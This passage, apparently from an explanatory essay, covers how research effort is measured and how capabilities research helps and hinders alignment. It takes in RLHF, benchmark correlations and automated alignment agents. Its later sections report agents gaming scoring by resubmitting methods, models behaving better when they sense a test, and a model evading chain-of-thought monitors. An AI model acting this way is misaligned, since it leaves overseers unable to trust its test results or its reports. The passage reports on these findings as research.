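The common rate can be found without knowing the gap. Taking 80% of the first equation and 20% of the second gives −0.08 × G and +0.08 × G, which cancel. The long-run growth rate is therefore

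λ × [0.8 × ln(ηs for instruments) + 0.2 × ln(ηs for medicine)]

The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are the leading left eigenvector of the table of exponents, Ω. In general, the weights a add up to 1 and satisfy a′ = a′Ω. This means that a field's weight is the sum of all fields' weights, each multiplied by how much that field depends on the field being weighted. Liu and Ma call these weights innovation centrality.

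They are also the shares of researchers that produce the fastest long-run growth. With a fixed total number of researchers, the expression above is highest when 80% work on instruments. This raises the growth rate by 0.19λ compared with an even split, or about one percentage point a year if λ is 0.05.

Instruments get 80% of the weight, even though only 40% of medicine's direct sources are in instruments. This is because the earlier medical work that medicine builds on also drew on instruments. Instruments' share is 40% after tracing sources back one step, 60% after two and 70% after three, and it approaches 80% with further steps.

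Starting from instruments instead gives 90%, then 85%, then 82.5%, and also approaches 80%. After enough steps, the answer no longer depends on the starting field. That makes the weights useful for judging growth across the whole economy, but it removes the information needed to estimate the difficulty of a medical problem.

Another formula from Liu and Ma keeps some of this information, because it starts from what people value and gives less weight to later benefits. Each further step back counts for 1/(1 + ρ/λ) as much as the one before, where ρ measures impatience. Suppose people in the example value only medicine. If ρ equals λ, each step counts half as much as the last, and the best share of researchers for instruments is 27%. If ρ is a tenth of λ, the share is 67%. The formula therefore gives a reason to choose a particular rate per step, which citation distances alone did not. But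 the result is still a recommended split of researchers from now on, not the share of past instrument research to count towards medicine.

Liu and Ma estimated a real network from more than 36 million patents in over 40 patent systems, using citation shares in place of the exponents. Medical science, computing and semiconductors were among the most central of 131 technology classes. To test whether the links reflected real spillovers, they used tax changes that made research cheaper in some fields than in others. A field's output rose after extra innovation in the fields it cites, but not after extra innovation in those that cite it. This is better evidence of influence than a citation count, because if the fields had been growing for some shared reason, output would probably have risen in both cases.

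About 70% of the citations in American patents are to other American patents. In China, South Korea and Germany the domestic share is well below half, so counting only national research would miss more of the work that inventors there rely on.

*Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) estimated that the United States would gain more than 19.6% by allocating R&D as efficiently as Japan. The 2024 version estimates that a fully optimal allocation would bring a gain of about 8%, measured as an equivalent rise in consumption. An optimal allocation should help at least as much as matching Japan, so the lower estimate must reflect changes in the method or data.

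Even with perfect estimates, the network would not show what share of a field's work to count towards a particular problem. Computing has the same centrality whether the problem is protein structure prediction, which needed large amounts of computing, or Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles proved with almost none. A field can also be central because thousands of other problems use it, which is no reason to count more of its work towards this one.

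Someone could treat the named problem as a small field and count its papers' citations to other fields. For a solved problem, this would give a rough first estimate of what the solution borrowed, but for an unsolved problem it would mostly show what the unsuccessful attempts borrowed. In 1978, for example, papers on Fermat's Last Theorem would have mainly cited work on the old approach based on factorisation, and rarely work on the modular forms that Wiles later used.

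## Effort totals under narrow and broad boundaries

Analysts can use yearly spending records to measure the effort put into a problem that is still unsolved, but they have to choose which organisations and kinds of research to include.

### Whose research counts towards Moore's Law

The best-known series of this kind is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). It covers Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

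"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by adding up chip companies' research spending and dividing it by the average pay of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, rather than an actual headcount. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by this number. Because it treats growth as a steady 35% a year, an 18-fold rise in effort means an 18-fold fall in research productivity.

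In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues tested other ways of adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. In the narrow versions, they multiplied each company's research spending by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors. For Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. In the broad version, they counted all the research spending of specialist chip companies and used patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. Some versions also halved the weight of conglomerates and of newer companies that mainly make other kinds of chip, such as memory.

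| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, with half weights | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Broad, with half weights | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | 13.6% |

The last two rows are a poor guide to the industry's effort. Intel was a new company in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4% of the research in the baseline series that year, so its 347-fold rise mostly reflects its growth from a small company into a large one. Choosing Intel and AMD also depends on hindsight, because a forecaster in 1971 could not have known that they would make many of the chips that later defined Moore's Law.

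An earlier draft shows how much the starting year matters. In January 2017, Bloom and colleagues reported a 78-fold rise, with alternatives from 25-fold to 1,382-fold. That draft left out IBM, Toshiba and other large companies that did chip research alongside much other work. Bloom and colleagues were still working on using patents to estimate how much of those companies' spending was relevant. By September, the baseline estimate was an 18-fold rise.

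They don't say how much of the drop came from adding these companies, but Intel's share of the 1971 total suggests that most of it did. That share fell from 2.7% in the draft to 0.4% in the later version. If they measured Intel's own spending the same way both times, the estimated total for 1971 grew about sevenfold. The drop in measured growth from 78-fold to 18-fold then implies that the total for 2014 grew by only about half. Established companies did much of the early work, so leaving them out made the industry's initial effort look much smaller.

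The choice would also affect a forecast. Suppose the effort tally for an unsolved problem in chip design is growing at one of the rates in the table, and the forecaster keeps the upper bound at 200 times the tally, as in the earlier invented example. The chance of a solution within five years is then 4.5% at the narrow rate, 6.4% at the baseline rate and 12.8% at Intel's rate.

### Crops and medicine

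Bloom and colleagues also compared narrow and broad series of research effort for four American crops from 1969 to 2009. The narrow series covers research on the seeds, including cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad series adds research on protecting crops, such as herbicides and pesticides. For diseases, spending was hard to separate, so they counted publications. The broad series includes all publications on the disease, while the narrow series includes only those on clinical trials.

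| Subject | Rise in effort, narrow | Rise in effort, broad | Fall in research productivity, narrow | Fall in research productivity, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0 | 5.3 | 52.2 | 12.0 |
| Soybeans | 23.4 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 5.8 |
| Cotton | 10.6 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Wheat | 6.1 | 2.0 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| All cancers | 14.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Heart disease | 24.2 | 5.1 | 25.3 | 5.3 |

The figures are the factors by which research productivity fell, so the 0.6 for cotton means that it rose. Cotton research productivity fell by a factor of nearly four under the narrow series but rose by about 1.3% a year under the broad one. For cancer, the broad series shows almost no decline.

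The broad series rise more slowly because the added research was already large at the start. Seed research rose 10.6-fold while the total rose 1.7-fold, so seed research made up at most 16% of the total in 1969. For corn the limit is 23%. A broad boundary would have the opposite effect if the added research had started small and grown quickly.

For yields, the broad series is probably the better choice. Bloom and colleagues measured output as the harvest per acre planted, and a farmer who loses less of the crop to insects harvests more. Growth in output therefore includes the benefits of crop protection, so dividing it by seed research alone leaves out some of the research that produced it. But even the broad series excludes research on farm machinery and management, which may also have raised yields.

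### Spillovers counted as productivity

None of these boundaries includes research from other industries. In the working paper's section on possible errors, Bloom and colleagues consider a discovery in an unrelated branch of materials science that improves computer chips. They leave such work out of the effort series and argue that this doesn't threaten their conclusion, because outside help would make chip researchers look more productive, yet their measured productivity declined.

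This argument is sound if outside help grew over the period and made each chip researcher more effective, as in the multiplicative model. If it doubled their effectiveness between 1971 and 2014, research productivity would have fallen 36-fold without it instead of 18-fold, so the published figure would understate the decline.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" accepts in a footnote that its measure could mislead if spillovers were larger at the start of the period than at the end, but reports no known evidence of this. Under the additive model, spillovers need only have grown more slowly than directed effort for the measure to mislead. Suppose chip companies did one unit of research in 1971 and 18 in 2014, and outside work added nine units in both years. Total effective effort then rose from 10 to 27, so at a constant rate of progress, progress per unit fell by a factor of 2.7. The published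 method would still give a factor of 18.

Their choice suits their question of whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth, but it is less suitable for judging how hard a problem is. In a similar series for protein structure prediction, the growth of the Protein Data Bank would have appeared as rising productivity among the people making predictions. Someone who projected that trend forward would be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that biologists would keep adding structures at a similar pace.

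Comparisons between fields have the same weakness. If two groups of researchers are equally able but only one receives better instruments from elsewhere, that group's problem will appear easier. It is easier for as long as the instruments keep improving, but the comparison is a poor measure of how much work the problem would take without them.

### Lags and the stock of knowledge

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by that year's number of researchers, which implies that research raises productivity at once and that the gain lasts forever. But agricultural research often takes decades to reach most farms, and pests then evolve to overcome many of the improvements.

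Economists who study farming usually assume that productivity depends on a stock of knowledge, which they calculate as

Kₜ = w₀Rₜ + w₁Rₜ₋₁ + w₂Rₜ₋₂ + ...

Here Rₜ is research spending in year t, and each weight w gives the contribution of research done a given number of years earlier. The weights start near zero, rise as farmers adopt the results, and fall as the results become obsolete. One widely used version spreads them over 50 years and another over 35. Productivity is proportional to K raised to a fixed power.

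The ratio can therefore fall even when each unit of research adds as much to the stock as before. If research spending stays constant, new results eventually only replace obsolete ones, so the stock and productivity both stop growing. Steady growth requires rising research. For example, if research grows by 7% a year and the power is 0.3, productivity grows by about 2% a year indefinitely. Over 43 years, research rises 18-fold, so growth per researcher falls 18-fold.

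The objection leaves the raw numbers almost unchanged. Alston and Pardey agree that productivity growth per unit of research effort has fallen. By their measure, it fell 38-fold for the whole American economy between 1935 and 2005, close to the 41-fold fall since the 1930s in Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper. Alston and Pardey also argue that the working paper's figure uses a stock of research capital where it should use a yearly flow, but the series they criticise is gross investment, which is normally a flow.

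They disagree mainly about whether the decline shows that ideas are harder to find. Bloom and colleagues themselves say that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

Alston and Pardey also offer more direct evidence from wheat breeding. The number of new varieties that American farmers adopted each year rose from about eight in the mid-1950s to about 70 by the mid-2010s. From 1970, the number of wheat-breeding scientists fluctuated around 200. Alston and Pardey prefer to divide new varieties by the stock of knowledge. That ratio fell until the early 1990s, stayed flat for about a decade and then rose.

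This is good evidence that breeders did not get worse at producing varieties. It is weaker evidence about progress in growing wheat, because a new variety may be only slightly better than the one it replaces, or may just restore resistance to a disease. Yields grew by a roughly constant amount each year, so their percentage growth slowed. The two teams also disagree about effort. Bloom and colleagues found that spending on wheat seed research rose sixfold between 1969 and 2009, while the other team found a flat number of scientists. These results are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the different measures.

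Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern across American companies in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. In 45 years of data, they found that average patents per unit of research input rose. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since companies may file more of them for legal or commercial reasons. Still, both studies suggest that the apparent difficulty depends on whether researchers count new ideas or the economic growth that follows.

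An effort tally for a single problem already resembles a stock, because it includes past work as well as the current year's. Whether older work should count for less depends on the field, since a wheat variety can lose its resistance to a disease within a few years, while a correct theorem stays correct.

A constant lag makes little difference to a forecast if effort has been growing steadily, because it reduces past and future effort by about the same proportion. It can matter a lot after a sudden increase. In the earlier invented example, 5,000 person-years already spent and 5,000 more over the next five years gave a 13% chance of success. Suppose 4,000 of the first 5,000 were spent in the last five years, and research takes five years to have any effect. Then only 1,000 person-years have had a chance to succeed so far, and that total will reach 5,000 in five years. With the upper bound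 still at 1,000,000, the chance rises to 23%.

### What counts as an attempt at artificial general intelligence

A forecaster can also change the result by choosing a different measure of effort. Davidson treats the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a series of trials, each of which could have succeeded. He starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. With one trial per calendar year and 64 failures from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

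Davidson rejects this result because Laplace's rule assumes a 50% chance of success on the very first trial. He replaces the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, based partly on the record of other ambitious technologies. If this probability is 1/N, and n trials have failed, then with his preferred setting for how fast to learn from failure,

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n)

chance of success within the next m trials = m / (N + n + m − 1)

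His central value for N is 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance is 16/379, or 4.2%.

The start date often matters little in the formula. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 cuts the number of failures from 64 to 20, but N is still 300, so the chance rises only to 4.8%. The start date matters more when the first-trial probability is high, because the failures then make up more of the denominator. With N at 100, moving the start to 2000 raises the chance from 9% to 12%.

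Davidson's other trials are the 1% increases in researcher-years or computing power described earlier. The table gives his 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, based on the failure to develop it by the end of 2020.

| Trial based on | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
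| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The estimate depends on how many trials the coming years contain relative to past years. If each calendar year counts as one trial, the next 16 years contain 25% as many trials as the past 64. Suppose instead that each 1% increase in total researcher-years counts as one trial, and that the total grew 100-fold between 1956 and 2020 and will grow fivefold by 2036. The share then rises from 25% to about 35%.

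The late start also affects the researcher-year estimate more, raising it from 15% to 25%. This is presumably because the total counted since 2000 is smaller, so the same amount of future research raises that total by a larger percentage.

These measures also differ in how much outside work they include. Researcher-years cover the whole field of AI, so they include people building speech recognition or chess programs with no thought of general intelligence. Computing power measures the use of a general-purpose tool, and its growth depends heavily on the chip research behind Moore's Law. Calendar years don't explicitly measure anyone's work.

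Davidson averaged across the three measures. In his central case, he gave each an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, which produced an overall estimate of 8%. He gave computing power no weight in his low estimate of 1%, and 40% in his high estimate of 18%. He set these weights by intuition. Averaging reflects uncertainty about the right measure of effort but doesn't reduce it.

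### Comparing conjectures across centuries

Historians often know when someone posed a mathematical conjecture and when someone else proved it. In *On the Distribution of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*, Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette (2012) examined whether such dates could predict how long open problems would take. They could not reject a simple model in which each open conjecture has a 1% chance of being proved each year, for an average wait of 100 years. But they concluded that the data were too sparse, and conditions had changed too much over time, for a meaningful prediction.

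Growth in the number of mathematicians is a large part of the difficulty. Suppose 100 mathematicians were active in 1700 and the number doubled every 50 years. A conjecture that needed 50,000 person-years of work across the whole field would take about 149 years to prove if posed in 1700, but only 26 if posed in 1900. Anyone who looked only at the dates would conclude that the later problem was much easier.

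Counting mathematicians instead of years would correct for this only if attention to each problem grew along with the profession. But the number of open problems has grown too. If it grew as fast as the number of mathematicians, each conjecture would have received about as much attention in 1900 as in 1700, and calendar time would be the fairer measure. Bloom and colleagues face the same issue in the whole economy, where more researchers may be spread over more products. They respond by studying individual products, but most conjectures have no comparable record of who worked on them.

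Hisano and Sornette also note that the available list of conjectures is incomplete. Leaving out problems that are still open would make the record especially misleading. If every conjecture had a 1% chance of being proved each year, about 39% of those posed 50 years ago would have been proved by now. Someone who studied only those would conclude that a proof takes 23 years on average, when the true average is 100 years.

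Better tools are harder to correct for than a growing number of researchers. To compare an hour of work in 1700 with an hour in 1990, a forecaster would need to know how much the theory developed in between helps with the particular conjecture, and nobody can know that while the conjecture is still open.

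## What capabilities research has given alignment research, and what it has made harder

Computer chips made protein structure prediction easier without changing the shapes of proteins. Capabilities research has a more complicated effect on alignment because it produces both the tools that alignment researchers use and the systems they are trying to align. A more capable AI system may be a better research assistant but also harder to align.

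### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. By 2017 this worked well in games that keep score, but nobody could write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly. A system trained on a poor formula may earn a high reward while doing something its designers did not want.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the system learn the reward from people. A person watched two clips of a video game or a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to give higher rewards to the kind of behaviour people picked. If it gave the two clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, its predicted chance that a person would prefer the first was

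P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A second network learned to maximize this predicted reward while people kept comparing new clips of its behaviour. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula.

Most of the components came from earlier work. The equation above is a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, closely related to the system used to rate chess players. Several groups had already trained systems on human ratings or comparisons, though on simpler tasks. The general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms dated from 2015 and 2016, and the games and robot simulator were standard test environments. Christiano and colleagues described their main contribution as making human feedback work with deep neural networks on much more complex behaviour.

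"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites concerns that AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human values. It also presents a way to communicate complex goals as something that would make reinforcement learning useful for many more tasks. A counting rule based on motives could therefore put the paper under either alignment or capabilities.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in internet text. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored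 highly. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. By this measure, training on human feedback helped more than making the model over 100 times larger. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

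The training initially made the model worse at some standard language tasks, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They reversed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

InstructGPT depended on capabilities research, because without GPT-3 or a similar model the contractors would have had no answers worth ranking. In turn, this work by an alignment team helped the industry make its products useful. Most of the requests in the training data came from OpenAI's customers, who wanted a model that would follow instructions. OpenAI used the same general method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and other companies adopted it for their own commercial models.

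Developers still train models on people's preferences between answers, but few alignment researchers regard the method as a full solution. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general. The method also relies on people recognising a good answer, which becomes harder as models take on work that people cannot easily check. People may prefer a flattering or confident answer to a correct one.

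### Which safety scores rise with capability

People also tend to prefer answers from more capable models, so a test based on their preferences may measure capability as much as alignment. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how widespread this problem is among safety benchmarks, standard tests of properties such as honesty or resistance to misuse. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

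They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They used each model's value on it as its capability score.

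Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark, a higher safety score means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
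| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that fit human preferences | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
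| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safety training | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely tied to capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

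The WMDP result follows almost directly from the test's design. Knowing more hazardous science lowers a model's score, so a model that has learned more biology will usually do worse. The sycophancy result is more informative, because a model can know more without agreeing more with its user.

Small changes to a test could reverse the result. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions about people from different groups. When the text didn't contain enough information to answer, scores had a −37.3% correlation with capability. When the text did contain enough, the correlation was 76.8%, probably because the question then mainly tests reading comprehension. The choice of measure also changed the result for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because accuracy is built into it. A measure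 of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

### Later tests of the same question

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a larger set of 56 benchmarks and 53 models to test whether benchmarks said to measure the same property rank models in a similar order. Benchmarks for safety properties often did not. The BBQ accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, which agrees with the earlier finding. Desai and colleagues add that this score is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

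*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses data from Ren and colleagues to compare safety benchmarks that were not closely tied to capability. Many of these benchmarks had little relation to one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. "Safety" in these studies therefore covers separate properties, and greater capability can improve one while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

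The size of a correlation can also depend on which models are in the sample. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether the record of an agent's actions is safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that models recognised correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 among the first nine models, but at 0.16 among 20. Another R-Judge score, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated with general knowledge at 0.71 among the 20. The *Safetywashing* results come from 26 chat models, which is a larger sample than nine but still small.

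Wang and colleagues also found that, outside those benchmarks, models with more general knowledge tended to do better at simulated customer service for a shop (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The researchers ran each model only once per test and described their analyses as exploratory.

Two other studies found little connection between capability and good behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models would lie under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their Chatbot Arena ratings. Researchers disagree, however, about what Chatbot Arena measures. *PropensityBench* uses it as a measure of capability, whereas *Safetywashing*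 lists it as an alignment benchmark.

### Why a correlation doesn't settle the matter

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities may just be a poor test of safety. If TruthfulQA mainly measures factual knowledge, rising scores show that models know more facts, not that they are more willing to tell the truth.

Safety and capability could also rise together in finished models without either affecting the other, because the companies that build the most capable models may spend the most on alignment training. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. The correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench, so differences in later training cannot explain the whole pattern.

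A rank correlation also ignores the size of improvements. If three increasingly capable models resist 10%, 11% and 12% of attacks, the correlation with capability is 100%, even though the best model fails to resist 88% of them. The pattern among existing models also may not continue in much more capable ones.

A low correlation is equally weak evidence that capabilities research has contributed nothing. Every chat model in the sample is a neural network that runs on modern chips, and anyone who trains one to resist jailbreaks relies on both. Because all the models share these inputs, comparing them cannot show what the inputs contributed. The correlation measures what accompanies further gains in capability, but anyone tallying effort must also account for the work that made the first useful model possible.

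Ren and colleagues conclude from their results that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models will not fix. They do not conclude that more capable models are safer overall, because the progress that improves some safety scores also gives models more dangerous knowledge.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Capable models have recently begun to do some alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy in other models with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

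A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them ten kinds of failure to mitigate, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the human researchers chose a small open model that exhibited it and three to five benchmarks that measured it.

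Other agents first surveyed the published research. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code to an automated monitor. The monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it. The program disqualified any method that caused a statistically clear drop on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. The agent then repeated the process.

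The best method for each failure closed part of the gap to a perfect score, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Almost all of the gains also appeared in open-ended conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the failure.

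The check on general ability was fairly loose and would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Some of the safety gains may therefore have come with a larger loss of capability than the word "preserved" suggests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of about six hours of searching.

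Chen and colleagues warn against reading the results as a direct contest between human researchers and agents. The human researchers could not test an idea and revise it, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

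The agents also relied on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published work from one sycophancy run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. This is only suggestive, because the researchers ran each version once.

In a smaller experiment, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on tests of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The experiment used about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its earlier model, Llama 2-Chat. The tests covered only those ten failures, so the result does not show that 2,400 examples can replace full alignment training.

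Tests already existed for all these failures. Many of the hardest problems in alignment have no tests, so a human has to judge whether the research is right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives several reasons to expect that agents' mistakes on such problems would be harder to catch than human ones. Training favours the errors that reviewers miss, agents may make mistakes that do not look like human mistakes, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Even where tests existed, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance, and none became a reported result.

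### Directed effort or a tool?

The agents' runs count as directed effort because their purpose was to fix alignment failures. Claude Opus 4.8 is a general-purpose tool that Anthropic sells for many other uses, so most of the work of building it is adjacent effort.

Even the directed part is difficult to express in person-years. Five agents worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures, for a total of at most 2,400 agent-hours. If an agent-hour counts as an hour of a person's work, that is at most 1.2 person-years, at 2,000 hours a year. But Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At $4 an hour the runs cost at most $9,600, or about 0.05 person-years at the $200,000 rate used for the case histories. The two estimates differ by a factor of 25, and both leave out the graphics chips and the people who designed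 the study.

The results also partly fit both the additive and the multiplicative model. The agents did no better when given a human idea to start from, which suggests that running more agents could add effort without adding people. But people chose the failures, checked the benchmarks and set the rules. For that part of the work, the agents made researchers more productive but did not replace them.

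### New problems that come with capability

More capable models have also made some alignment work harder. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to consider a set of rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models became more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. The researchers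 therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would last outside testing. Evaluation awareness also rose during reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, so it was not just a side effect of the new alignment training.

Researchers often try to detect bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this method has become less reliable. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. It avoided detection in some adversarial tests. OpenAI's documentation for the model describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

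OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. OpenAI also notes that its evidence on evading monitors comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade them. But if some of the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, lower monitorability would make the fall in flags less reassuring.

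Astra also raised the standard that alignment has to meet. OpenAI classed it as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A weaker model with the same faults could have done less damage. In response, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly during development and monitors it for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with software tools, which takes significant computing power.

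These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of capability. OpenAI changed Astra's training data, how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, and other parts of its training, so different training might have produced an equally capable model that was easier to monitor. New problems appeared with more capable models, but they may have been avoidable.

If capability does raise the difficulty of alignment, it weakens the assumption in Cotton-Barratt's threshold model that difficulty is unknown but fixed. In the earlier invented example, total effort doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 person-years over five years, and the chance of success was 13%. If difficulty also rose by half over those five years, 10,000 person-years would be enough only if the problem needed less than about 6,700 at today's difficulty, and the chance would fall to 5%. If difficulty grew as fast as total effort, the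 chance would be zero.

### The missing comparison

All of this evidence comes from years when capabilities research was growing quickly. No published study appears to have measured how fast alignment research would progress if capabilities research were held back.

A direct test would limit one group of alignment researchers to the models and tools of a particular year, give a similar group each new generation as it appeared, and compare their progress. If both groups tried to align the old models, the comparison would show how much newer tools help. It would miss the new problems that newer models bring, so some of the second group would also have to work on aligning the newer models. Comparing progress would then require a measure of alignment that means the same thing for weak and strong models, and the benchmark studies suggest that none exists yet.

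The work on automated researchers covers only part of this. Chen and colleagues kept the small model and the training time fixed for each failure, but the research agents were built from a far more capable model. To test which parts of the system mattered, they removed the shared results, the survey of published work or internet access, but did not reduce the agents' capability.

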